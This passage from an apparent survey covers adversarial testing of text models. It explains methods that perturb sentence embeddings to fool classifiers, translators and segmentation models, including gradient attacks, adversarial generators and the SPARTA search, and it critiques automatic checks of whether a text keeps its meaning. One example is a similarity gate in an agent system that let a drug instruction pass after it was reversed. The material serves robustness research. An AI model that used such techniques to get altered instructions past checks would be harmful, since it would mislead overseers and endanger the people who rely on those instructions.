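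A tester could instead fix a maximum distance and count the inputs with no failure inside it. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) define a score of this kind for images in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*. They also train a separate generative model for each class, which makes an altered image more likely to stay in its original class. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* gets a similar effect with one generator that takes the intended class as an input. This would be harder for NLI, where the same hypothesis can have any of the three labels depending on the premise, so the generator would need both the premise and the intended label.

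Even with these safeguards, latent distance was closer to a measure of accuracy than of robustness against noise. Buzhinsky and colleagues trained five classifiers to label photos of faces as female or male. They trained one in the ordinary way and another on images with visible noise.

| Training | Accuracy | Average pixel distance to a failure | Average latent distance to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
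| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 |
| With noisy images | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 |

Training with noise made the classifier about three and a half times as hard to fool by changing pixels, but had almost no effect on its latent distance. Across the face and scene classifiers, latent distance rose with accuracy and had no positive relationship with robustness to pixel changes. For handwritten digits, latent distance and robustness to pixel changes were positively related.

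Buzhinsky and colleagues speculate that this may be because accuracy measures failures on random natural examples, while latent distance measures failures on the worst natural examples nearby. Their classifiers were small, and the results may not carry over to text, but Zhao and colleagues found something similar for NLI, where latent distance ranked the three models in the same order as test accuracy. Latent distance may therefore be most useful when a tester has no labels and can't measure accuracy directly.

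Dia and colleagues handle the assumption differently, counting a changed hypothesis as adversarial only if someone has checked by hand that the pair keeps its original label. This makes the test fair, but a person has to read every result.

### Dropped verbs in translation

Zhao and colleagues also used the search on machine translation, sending perturbed English sentences to Google Translate in October 2017 and examining the German output. Because a translation is not a class label, they replaced the condition that the output of $f$ must change with a probing function, a small program that checks the translation for a chosen property.

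One of these probes looked for English sentences whose German translation contains "stehen" ("stand"). Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", the search found "A man and woman stand on the bench". The translation is correct, so this isn't a failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest such searches could help language learners.

Another probe searched for perturbed English sentences that contained two chosen verbs but whose German translations contained only one of them. The translation of "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating" kept both verbs. The printed translation of the perturbed sentence "People sitting in a living room eating" had no verb for "eating" and instead used a compound noun, "Wohnzimmeressen" (roughly "living-room meal").

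The perturbed sentence can differ in meaning from the original because the probe compares the translation with the perturbed sentence. Moving the people from a restaurant to a living room, for example, doesn't invalidate the test. The vector search only has to produce varied, readable English.

The search sometimes finds unnatural sentences, such as "A man is laughing walking down the ground", which came back as German for "A man laughs on the floor". A good translator might also struggle with that sentence, so the error is weak evidence of a fault. Zhao and colleagues say that Google's system often dropped English words ending in "-ing", but they print only a handful of examples and don't report how often the search found one. A probe that looks for particular words could also reject a correct translation that uses a synonym.

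The clearest translation mistake came from a natural-sounding sentence. The search started with "She is cooking food while wearing a dress" and found "She is cooking dressed for a wedding". The German translation omits "dressed", so it means "She cooks for a wedding".

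## Later ways of moving the vector

Zhao and colleagues choose directions at random, so the result of one sample doesn't help them choose the next. Their search can take thousands of runs of the target model for a single sentence. Later researchers guided the search with gradients, trained generators to produce misleading text directly, or used reinforcement learning to decide where to sample.

### Following the gradient

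A tester who can see inside the target model can calculate which direction pushes it towards a wrong answer. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Sentence Generation with Gradient-based Perturbation*, applied the fast gradient sign method to sentence vectors. Their target model labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Its encoder turns a review into a vector $z$ of 512 numbers, and a small network $h$ reads the label from that vector. They trained a decoder to turn $z$ back into the review, then moved the vector as follows:

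$$z' = z - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z L(h(z), \bar{y})\big)$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the opposite of the original label, and $L$ is the loss for predicting it. Because of the minus sign, the step lowers this loss and so raises the model's confidence in the opposite label. The decoder then generates a new review from $z'$, which requires a single gradient calculation instead of a random search.

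With $\epsilon$ at 0.02, they showed 600 altered reviews to paid online raters and sent the same reviews to Amazon's commercial sentiment service. The service's accuracy fell from 77% on the originals to 61%. But the raters gave the altered reviews their original label only 46.6% of the time, so the service agreed with the original labels more often than people did. Part of the fall in accuracy may therefore be the service correctly noticing that a review now said something else. (The reviews were at most 30 word pieces long, so the raters might have disagreed with some of the labels even before the change.)

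The design makes such reversals likely. The vector $z$ holds the features that the classifier uses to judge sentiment, so the direction that changes the classifier's output to "negative" probably leads towards the vectors of negative reviews. The decoder has learned to write negative reviews from those vectors. In one example, the description of a tyre shop's staff changes from "very friendly, knowledgeable, and incredibly helpful" to "pretty busy, not knowledgeable". Hsieh and colleagues present this gradual change of sentiment as an advantage of their method. It would be useful for rewriting reviews, but a robustness test needs the sentiment to stay the same.

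Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, used an autoencoder separate from the target model, which sorts news stories into four topics. They trained the autoencoder to reconstruct stories and also to produce vectors from which a small classifier could read the topic. They then moved each vector by $\epsilon = 0.05$ per entry in the direction that raised the target model's loss:

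$$z' = z + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z L(f(D(z)), y)\big)$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $f$ the target model. This gradient is harder to get than the one Hsieh and colleagues used, because $D(z)$ is a series of words, and a tiny change to $z$ usually changes none of them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) points out the same obstacle. Sooksatra and colleagues don't explain how they got round it.

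Their attack changed the predicted topic of 15% of world news stories, 25% of business stories, 28% of sports stories and 33% of science and technology stories. But the decoder often wrote a different story even without a perturbation. It turned a report about American cyclists winning Olympic medals into one about cricket between India and Australia, and a report about Burundi into one about Gaza. Sooksatra and colleagues accept these reconstructions because the topic is the same. The experiment can therefore show that the classifier misclassifies some generated news, but not that rewording a particular story changes the predicted topic.

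They also don't report having readers check the labels. In one of their three printed examples, the classifier clearly mislabels a story about the Houston Astros baseball team as world news. In another, the label on a story about Google's shares changes from business to science and technology, and either label is defensible.

Dia and colleagues tried to limit how much the text could change. One encoder gives the sentence's vector $z$, and a second encoder learns to produce a nearby vector $z'$. Its training target is $z$ plus small steps along directions calculated from the vectors of other sentences, which should keep $z'$ in the part of the latent space that real sentences occupy. The decoder then writes $x'$ from $z'$. In simplified form, the training minimises

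$$\|x - x'\| - \log\big(1 - P(y \mid x')\big)$$

where $P(y \mid x')$ is the probability that the target model gives to the correct label. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second gets smaller as the target model loses confidence in the correct label. (The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would reward correct answers.) While the reconstruction error is above a set limit, training only tries to reduce it. Once the error is below the limit, training also tries to mislead the target model.

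The limit applies to word vectors, so the decoder can still choose a nearby word that changes the label. For the premise "A skier", the hypothesis "Someone is skiing" became "Man is skiing", and the classifier correctly changed its answer from entailment to neither. Dia and colleagues removed such cases by hand. In a better example, with a premise about three dogs, the hypothesis "There are four dogs" became "There are five dogs", and the classifier wrongly stopped labeling it a contradiction.

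In their pilot study, people judged 83.7% of the new hypotheses sound and 60.4% similar to the originals. Zhao and colleagues' method scored about four points lower on both measures, but the study used only 20 hand-picked pairs for each method, so the difference could easily be chance.

Dia and colleagues also point out that small changes to the vector often have no effect on the decoded text, while large ones can turn it into nonsense. A more accurate decoder doesn't solve this, because the better it reconstructs the original sentence, the harder it becomes to get a different sentence with the same meaning.

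### Training a generator to mislead

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, trained a VAE that can write adversarial text with no original sentence at all. Its decoder receives a random vector and a class, such as "positive". It should then write a film review that people would call positive and the target model would call negative. The training loss is

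$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} + \phi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \sum_k \mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}^{k}$$

The first term is the usual VAE loss. The second is low when the target model gives the wrong label, and $\phi$ sets its weight. The last term comes from a set of discriminators, one for each class $k$, trained to distinguish generated reviews from real reviews of that class. The generator is trained to produce reviews that the discriminators classify as real. To get a gradient through the choice of words, Ren and colleagues replace each chosen word during training with a weighted blend of all the word vectors in the vocabulary.

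The trained generator can also alter an existing review. It misled the target model on 87.1% of a set of short reviews and 92.8% of a set of longer IMDB reviews. Each new text took 0.014 seconds to generate, because the generator no longer needs to run the target model.

Ren and colleagues then generated reviews from scratch, with and without the discriminators, and read 100 from each version to check whether they matched the intended label.

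| Reviews | Discriminators | Target model misled | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Short | no | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 12% |

The version without discriminators has a slightly higher success rate, but most of its reviews have the wrong label. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to make the target model classify a positive review as negative is to put a word like "bad" in it. A discriminator can learn to detect this because real positive reviews contain such words less often.

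About a quarter of the reviews are invalid even with the discriminators. When Ren and colleagues added generated reviews to the target model's training data, its accuracy on further generated reviews rose from 0 to over 90%. But if people would agree with only about three quarters of the intended labels, a model that matches over 90% of them has probably learned patterns specific to the generator as well as the sentiment of reviews. The test also can't show how a small change affects the model's answer, because a review written from scratch has no original to compare it with.

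Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating natural adversarial examples with universal perturbations for text classification*, looked for a single perturbation that works on every input. Like Zhao and colleagues, they used ARAE with an inverter. They followed the gradient of the target model's loss to find one vector $\delta$, and added it to the vector $z_i$ of each text:

$$x'_i = D(z_i + \delta) \quad \text{for every text } i$$

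After finding $\delta$, a tester can perturb a new text with one addition and one decoding. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* also looks for one perturbation for many inputs, but it uses ARAE to generate a phrase that the tester adds to each text. Gao and colleagues object that texts with an added phrase look unnatural.

Their shared perturbation lowered the accuracy of ESIM, an NLI model, from 88.35% to 2.26% on SNLI pairs labelled as entailment. But changing a hypothesis can easily make this label wrong, because many changes add something the premise doesn't support. If $\delta$ changed every hypothesis in this way, even a perfect model would score 0% against the original labels. Readers can therefore learn little about ESIM from the size of the fall unless they also count how many of the new hypotheses still follow from their premises.

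### SPARTA

SPARTA, which Zinkovich and colleagues introduced in October 2025, returns to black-box sampling but uses each round of samples to choose where to sample next. It perturbs SONAR vectors, so the tester doesn't have to train an autoencoder for each kind of text.

The target models perform reasoning segmentation. They receive a picture and a query that may describe an object only indirectly, such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" They output a mask that marks the object's pixels. A paraphrase of the query is label-preserving if it refers to the same object, because the correct mask is then the same.

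To score a predicted mask $\hat{m}$ against the correct mask $m$, the program divides the area they share by the total area they cover, a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\hat{m}, m) = \frac{|\hat{m} \cap m|}{|\hat{m} \cup m|}$$

If each mask covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is $80/120$, or about 0.67.

For each query, SPARTA learns a policy, which here is a Gaussian distribution over SONAR vectors. The policy has a mean $\mu$, which starts at the original query's vector $z_0$, and a separate spread for each entry of the vector. The search repeats these steps 100 times:

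1. Draw 32 vectors from the policy.
2. Decode each one into a query and run the target model on it with the picture.
3. Give each vector the reward $R = -\mathrm{IoU}(\hat{m}, m)$, so that a worse mask earns a higher reward.
4. Adjust the mean and the spreads to make the better vectors more likely.
5. Decode the new mean and save the result as a candidate paraphrase.

This adds up to 3,200 runs of the target model for one query, more than the 2,600 that the random search needed to reach a distance of 0.26. But SPARTA makes fuller use of its runs, because even a query that lowers the IoU only slightly helps show which way to move.

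In the fourth step, SPARTA compares each reward with a learned estimate of the usual reward. The difference, rescaled within the batch, is the advantage $A_i$, which is positive for vectors that did more damage than expected. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability density of a vector under the new policy divided by its density under the old one. The policy update maximises the average of

$$\ell_i = \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 0.8, 1.2)\,A_i\big)$$

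where clipping replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a vector has an advantage of 1.5. Making it 1.2 times as likely gives a term of 1.8, and making it twice as likely still gives only 1.8. The update therefore gains nothing by changing the policy drastically on the evidence of 32 samples. This rule comes from proximal policy optimisation, a standard method of reinforcement learning.

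The full loss also trains the reward estimate $V$ and penalises distance from the original vector:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (R_i - V)^2 + 50{,}000\,\|\mu - z_0\|^2$$

where $n$ is 32. Moving the mean by 0.01 adds 5 to the loss, and moving it by 0.02 adds 20. This keeps the search near the original, but it limits the distance between vectors and not the difference in meaning. A negated sentence can have a SONAR vector very close to the original's, as in the example about grant funding that "may not be available". The loss has no term for grammar either.

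SPARTA also needs a reward that changes gradually. If every sample in a batch had the same reward, the search would have almost nothing to learn from. To use the method on a classifier, a tester would probably have to reward a drop in the probability of the correct label, not just a change of answer.

### What SPARTA found

Zinkovich and colleagues tested six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) on 300 queries from each of two datasets, ReasonSeg and LLMSeg-40k. Four are versions of LISA, the first model built for this task, and the other two are LISA++ and GSVA.

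They compared SPARTA with three other methods. GBDA uses gradients to replace individual tokens. The simplest method asks the language model Qwen3-32B for one paraphrase. PAIR asks Qwen3-32B for a series of paraphrases, each time giving it the IoU that the previous one produced.

A method succeeds on a query if it finds a paraphrase that lowers the IoU by at least 5% of its original value and passes an automatic check of meaning and grammar. The table gives the success rates, with the best of the three other methods for comparison.

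| Target model | LLMSeg-40k, best other method | LLMSeg-40k, SPARTA | ReasonSeg, best other method | ReasonSeg, SPARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA 7B | 30.9% | 48.7% | 32.9% | 47.4% |
| LISA 7B (explanatory) | 32.5% | 49.5% | 29.0% | 32.3% |
| LISA 13B | 26.8% | 46.0% | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| LISA 13B (explanatory) | 27.5% | 47.4% | 25.4% | 39.9% |
| LISA++ 7B | 20.9% | 29.1% | 36.0% | 28.2% |
| GSVA 13B | 31.8% | 53.2% | 28.2% | 46.2% |

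SPARTA does best in every row except LISA++ on ReasonSeg, where PAIR beats it. Zinkovich and colleagues also average the success rate over all sizes of IoU drop. On that measure, PAIR also beats SPARTA against the explanatory version of LISA 7B on ReasonSeg, but only by 14.6 to 14.0, which is effectively a tie with 300 queries.

A 5% drop in IoU, such as from 0.80 to 0.76, counts as a success even though few users would notice it, but most of SPARTA's successes must have been much larger. For LISA 7B on LLMSeg-40k, the success rate is still 42.4% when the required drop is 10%, and it averages 26.6% over all sizes of required drop. If those sizes run from 0 to 100%, this average equals the mean percentage loss of IoU per query, counting queries without an accepted paraphrase as zero. Fewer than half of the queries account for nearly all of that loss, so the successful paraphrases must have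 removed about half of the original IoU on average.

The comparison is not entirely fair because the methods get different numbers of attempts. SPARTA saves up to 100 candidates for each query and keeps the most damaging one that passes the check, while the simple Qwen method gets one attempt and PAIR gets ten. Zinkovich and colleagues say they gave PAIR ten to match SPARTA's number of iterations, but their settings list 100 iterations for SPARTA. A single Qwen paraphrase succeeded on 30.9% of queries for LISA 7B, so some of SPARTA's lead may come from having more attempts. Testing 100 Qwen paraphrases per query would show how much the latent search itself contributes.

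SPARTA also misses many failures. When Zinkovich and colleagues took the most damaging valid paraphrase from any of the four methods, the success rate against LISA 7B on LLMSeg-40k rose from 48.7% with SPARTA alone to 66.0%. For about one query in six, another method found a failure that SPARTA missed, so a low success rate for any one method is weak evidence that a model is robust.

Combining the methods gives a better comparison of the models, but measuring success by the relative drop in IoU can make a weak model look worse than it is. If a mask starts with an IoU of 0.20, a drop of 0.01 counts as a success. This may affect GSVA, which had one of the highest combined success rates. Zinkovich and colleagues measured an average IoU per image of 44.8% for its released version on ReasonSeg, compared with the 50.5% its developers had reported.

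Zinkovich and colleagues acknowledge that neither SPARTA nor the other methods guarantee valid paraphrases. The check for meaning comes after the search, so many of the 3,200 runs may test queries whose meaning has changed. The researchers also say some accepted paraphrases may seem unnatural to people, which they attribute to the limits of current autoencoders. Their analysis of SONAR shows that its vectors mix different properties. For example, one entry has a correlation of −0.956 with sentence length. A small change to that entry could therefore make the decoder add or drop words, although SPARTA's loss treats it like a change in any other direction.

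### Perturbing word embeddings without decoding

All of these methods end with a sentence that someone can read. When Miyato and colleagues train on perturbed word embeddings, they skip that step and feed the shifted vectors straight into the rest of the model. If $v$ is the list of all the numbers in the text's word embeddings, the perturbation is

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_v J(\theta, v, y)$$

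where $J$ is the model's loss. If the gradient $g$ were $(3, 4)$, its length would be 5, and with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the perturbation would be $(0.3, 0.4)$. The fast gradient sign method would have moved both numbers by the same amount. This version moves them in proportion to the gradient and fixes the total length of the move.

The formula comes from treating the loss as a straight line near $v$, as *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) describes in its own use of the method. Under that approximation,

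$$J(v + r) \approx J(v) + g \cdot r$$

For a given length $\epsilon$, $g \cdot r$ is largest when $r$ points along the gradient, and the loss then rises by $\epsilon\|g\|$. As with images, a random perturbation of the same length changes the loss far less. For a text of 100 words with 256 numbers each, the change is typically about 1/160 as large.

At each training step, the model learns to give the correct label to both the original vectors and the shifted ones. For texts without labels, Miyato and colleagues use a variant called virtual adversarial training. It finds the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction, then trains the model so that this perturbation changes the prediction less.

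They report that the models overfit less to accidental features of the training texts and that the word embeddings improve. The embeddings plausibly improve because training pushes apart the vectors for words such as "good" and "bad". If these vectors are similar, a small shift from one towards the other can reverse the prediction. The method also takes little computation, because it needs only an extra gradient calculation and no search through possible words.

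The shifted vectors fall between the vectors of words in the vocabulary, so they don't correspond to any text, and rounding them to the nearest words can change the meaning. If the shift is small, every word rounds back to itself and the text doesn't change.

Rounding also weakens the attack. Ren and colleagues used rounding with the fast gradient sign method and misled their target model on only 25.7% of the short film reviews and 36.2% of the IMDB reviews.

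A moved vector has no text to read, so nobody can check its label, and developers who train on it assume that the old label still applies. This does little harm in training, because they can measure the model's accuracy on real texts afterwards. In a robustness test, the result would depend on whether the assumption was true. If a model changed its answer on vectors that no text can produce, nobody could say whether the new answer was wrong, and no user could cause the failure by typing.

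Newer methods perturb a language model's hidden states, the vectors it calculates in its middle layers. *Latent Paraphrasing* (2024) describes a small network inside a model's layers that learns to imitate the effect of rewording during training. The network $g_\phi$ produces a vector the same size as a token's hidden state $h$, and the model multiplies the two entry by entry. The developers first run real paraphrases through the model and record the average and spread of the resulting vectors, then train the network to reproduce that average and spread. This bases the perturbations on real text, but a perturbed state can fit the average and spread without matching any particular paraphrase.

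Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, use the model's own loss as a stand-in for meaning. They started from an observation about Llama 2 13B. Across 100 user requests with ten paraphrases each, the paraphrase that got the worst response tended to have a hidden state further from the original's. The link was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.36 between this distance and the fall in quality. Their training method therefore looks for the largest perturbation $\delta$ that barely changes the loss:

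$$\max_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon$$

Here $J_0$ is the model's loss on a good response to the original request, and $J_\delta$ is its loss on the same response after the perturbation. Fu and Barez then hold $\delta$ fixed and train the model to lower $J_\delta$. They call the perturbed state a "continuous paraphrase" and reason that a real paraphrase usually won't raise the loss much.

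But a stable loss doesn't show that the meaning is the same. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the largest city in France?" have the same answer, so a perturbation could turn one question into the other without affecting the loss. The condition is closer to label preservation, as measured by the model's own loss. It would probably also exclude the paraphrases that the training is meant to help with, because the model handles those badly and they would raise the loss.

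The method still brought a small improvement. Fu and Barez compared the trained models' responses with GPT-4's, using the worst response to any of the ten paraphrases of each request. The judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the trained model's response 0.5 to 4 percentage points more often after this training than after ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases as normal text and people checked them, so this result doesn't depend on what the perturbed vectors mean. But with only 100 requests, a gain near the bottom of that range could easily be chance.

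## Checking by machine that the meaning survived

A search through latent space can produce thousands of sentences for one input, more than people can read. Testers therefore use a program to decide which changed texts are close enough to the original. The usual methods are to count the edits, compare the two texts' embeddings, check whether each text entails the other, or ask a language model.

None of these methods accounts for the task unless the tester designs it to. Suppose the original sentence is "The hotel near the station was not clean".

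| Changed text | Possible source | Words edited | Still a negative review? | Still gives the right location? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel near the station was clean | deletion | 1 | no | yes |
| The hotel was not clean | deletion | 3 | yes | no |
| The hotel near the airport was not clean | decoded vector | 1 | yes | no |
| The hotel by the station was dirty | decoded vector | 3 | yes | yes |

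### Edit distance

Edit distance is the number of word or character changes needed to turn one text into another. Programs often divide it by the length of the longer text, so deleting one word out of eight gives 0.125. It is exact and takes little compute, and the tester chooses the largest change to allow. Morris and colleagues consider such a limit useful when the edits are misspellings, because a reader can correct a few wrong letters.

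A limit on the number of words changed can allow an edit that reverses the meaning and rule out a paraphrase. A limit of two words would do both in the table.

This pattern is common. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared short software and clinical instructions with reversed and faithfully reworded versions. To measure shared wording, Frias divided the number of words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. The average was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for complete rewordings. People usually reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word, but a complete rewording replaces nearly every word.

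### Cosine similarity

Comparing embeddings should solve this problem, because two sentences can have similar vectors without sharing any words. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between $u = (3,4)$ and $v = (4,3)$ is $24/25$, or 0.96. The tester accepts a changed text if this score is above a threshold. Morris and colleagues show that for vectors of length 1, a minimum cosine of $t$ is the same as a maximum distance of $\sqrt{2-2t}$. With a threshold of 0.98, the tester therefore accepts every text whose vector is within 0.2 of the original's. This region is like the $\epsilon$-ball used for images, but there is no guarantee that everything inside it looks the same to a person.

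Embedding models can score a sentence as closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, as an example in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) shows. People rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to the original sentence, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", scoring it 0.96 out of 1. One widely used embedding model gave this paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the original and gave the negation 0.94. Of the nine models in the example, eight scored the negation higher and one scored the two equally.

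The example is worse than average. Across a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated at least 0.8, the negation scored higher than the paraphrase about 23% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, this happened 52% of the time.

Part of the reason may be the rating scale that researchers use to evaluate embedding models. On this scale, 0.8 means only unimportant details differ, and 0.6 means the texts are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing. Even a perfect model could therefore give a score of 0.6 after a deletion that removes the one fact a question depends on. Cao also points out that the scale is mainly about topic and doesn't explicitly cover negation.

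Frias examined a similarity check in a working system of AI agents. The check was meant to block rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, and it blocked any whose cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It blocked none of 56 harmful changes. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608.

A higher threshold would hardly have helped. The harmful changes scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Even a threshold tuned on the test data had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and faithful rewrites) of at most 0.58, when guessing gives 0.50. The check was worst at detecting changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should". It did about as well as chance on deleted conditions.

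The embeddings did contain some of the missing information. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best embedding models ranked a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. But in ordinary text, differences in wording affect the score enough to hide this signal. The best threshold for close wordings typically differed by 0.26 from the best one for distant wordings, so no single threshold suits both.

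Frias's sets are small, with ten pairs for each combination of wording and meaning, and a language model wrote them all in a similar style. The exact rates may differ for other texts, but Cao's much larger set shows the same weakness with negation.

### Choosing a threshold

The same similarity score can indicate different degrees of shared meaning in different embedding models. In Cao's tests, sentence pairs that people considered unrelated or nearly so mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.8, but E5 models scored them between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 that works for one model could therefore accept unrelated sentences with another.

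Morris and colleagues (2020) made the best-known attempt to set thresholds from human judgements. They examined TextFooler and the earlier synonym attack by Alzantot and colleagues, both of which had high reported success rates. They asked people to rate whether altered reviews preserved the meaning of the originals, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the earlier attack 2.70. In one successful TextFooler attack, "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive.

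TextFooler accepted a replacement word if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of words and raised this minimum to 0.9. They generated altered reviews at five thresholds for whole-text similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was the same, so the researchers chose 0.98. They also added a grammar checker and called the stricter attack TFAdjusted.

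The table shows how often each version fooled BERT, and what happened when they removed one of the new thresholds.

| Task | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without the word threshold | Without the whole-text threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
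| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

The average meaning rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three sets of reviews. Much of the attack's earlier success had therefore come from loose limits on meaning. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to the synonym attacks of the time when the edits must preserve meaning and grammar. But a strict threshold also rejects some good paraphrases, which leaves the attack fewer valid edits to try and probably explains part of the fall in its success.

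The thresholds, rather than a better search method, also explained why TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than the earlier attack. When both used the same thresholds, the earlier attack's search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% compared with 91.1% under the loose thresholds, and 12.0% compared with 10.6% under the strict ones), but it needed at least 40 times as many runs of the target model.

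The word threshold restricted the attack more than the whole-text threshold did. This is a problem for testers who use deletion or decoded vectors, because a deleted word has no replacement to compare it with, and the words of a decoded sentence may not correspond one to one with those of the original. These testers have only the whole-text score, which was 0.9608 for "administer the study drug".

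Many later tests use much lower thresholds than 0.98. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (*destroR*, 2025) tested sentiment classifiers for Bangla with paraphrases, back-translations and word swaps. They required a similarity of at least 0.7, measured with LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model. They don't explain how they chose this value, and they have not yet had people check the results.

They warn that LaBSE can overestimate how much meaning survives in very short Bangla texts, and some comments in their data are only two or three words long. In one successful attack, a comment meaning roughly "extraordinary, in a word" came back from translation as "it's unbelievable". The classifier's answer changed from positive to neutral, which is not clearly a mistake, because without context the new comment could express either praise or doubt.

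A different problem with long texts is that one changed word is a small part of the whole. In the example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, SONAR scored a negation above a harmless edit in a sentence of more than 30 words.

### Entailment in both directions

A model trained for NLI is better suited to detecting a reversal, because it learns to separate entailment from contradiction. Entailment has to be checked in both directions, since two texts mean the same thing only if each entails the other. "The hotel near the station was not clean" entails "The hotel was not clean", but the second sentence leaves out the location and so doesn't entail the first.

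Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, used this test to check reworded medical exam questions. They wanted to avoid embeddings because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can have similar vectors. For an original $p$ and a rewording $p'$, an NLI model gives probabilities of entailment $e$ and contradiction $c$ in each direction. The rewording passes if

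$$e(p \to p') \ge \tau_e, \quad e(p' \to p) \ge \tau_e, \quad c(p \to p') < \tau_c, \quad c(p' \to p) < \tau_c$$

With $\tau_e$ at 0.85, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.40 fail. Each rewording was tested with three NLI models, one trained on medical text, and accepted if it passed at least two.

GPT-4o-mini wrote ten rewordings of each of 200 questions, and 1,776 of the 2,000 passed. Two language models then judged these 1,776 and rejected 23. A clinician reviewed the same 1,776 without seeing the models' verdicts and rejected 15. The final set has 1,761 rewordings.

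People would presumably accept about 99% of the texts that pass the entailment test, but this doesn't show that the test caused the high figure. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini had already prohibited any change to facts, numbers, negation or severity, so most of the 2,000 texts may have preserved the meaning anyway. The clinician didn't review the 224 texts that failed, so we don't know how many good rewordings the test rejected.

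The threshold has a similar weakness. Alkaeed and colleagues tried values from 0.70 to 0.90 and chose 0.85 because the number of texts accepted by the language-model judges levelled off there. This makes the two checks agree with each other, but doesn't show that either agrees with people. (They also cite Morris and colleagues as finding that 38% of automatic edits change the meaning. In the original study, 38% is the share that introduced grammatical errors.)

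Two-way entailment rejects many texts that a tester would want to keep. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls this the "entailment trap". It pairs the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gives the year he published his book. The probability of entailment, averaged over both directions, was only 0.291.

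The NLI model is correct here, because the short answer doesn't entail the year. The pairs also differ in length as much as possible, so ordinary rewordings should score better. But with most deletions, too, the original entails the shortened text and not the reverse. With a perfect NLI model, requiring two-way entailment would reject almost every deletion that removes a detail, even when the detail is irrelevant to the task.

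Real NLI models also make the opposite mistake. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that one model gave a high probability of entailment to the fragment "Bar is at", apparently because its words also appeared in the source text. Deleting words often leaves fragments like this.

Frias tried replacing the cosine check with an NLI model. The model ranked faithful rewrites above harmful ones 83% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53% of the time on another set written separately. The second set had just 40 texts, and the 95% interval runs from 36% to 71%, so this is weak evidence that NLI fails. The result is a better reason to distrust a check tested on only one set of texts.

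### Language models as judges

A tester can also show both texts to a language model and ask whether they mean the same thing. Unlike with a fixed score, the tester can specify in the prompt which differences matter, but the verdict then depends on the prompt's wording.

The judge prompt in *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting factual errors, includes worked examples. In one, the judge rejects "She bought a car yesterday" as a version of "She bought a red car yesterday" because the colour is a "critical detail". In another, it accepts "A cat is lying on a mat" as a version of "The cat is sleeping on the mat", although a cat can lie down without sleeping. A judge that follows these examples would reject many harmless deletions and accept some changes of meaning. For a sentiment test, it would be better to ask the judge whether both texts express the same opinion.

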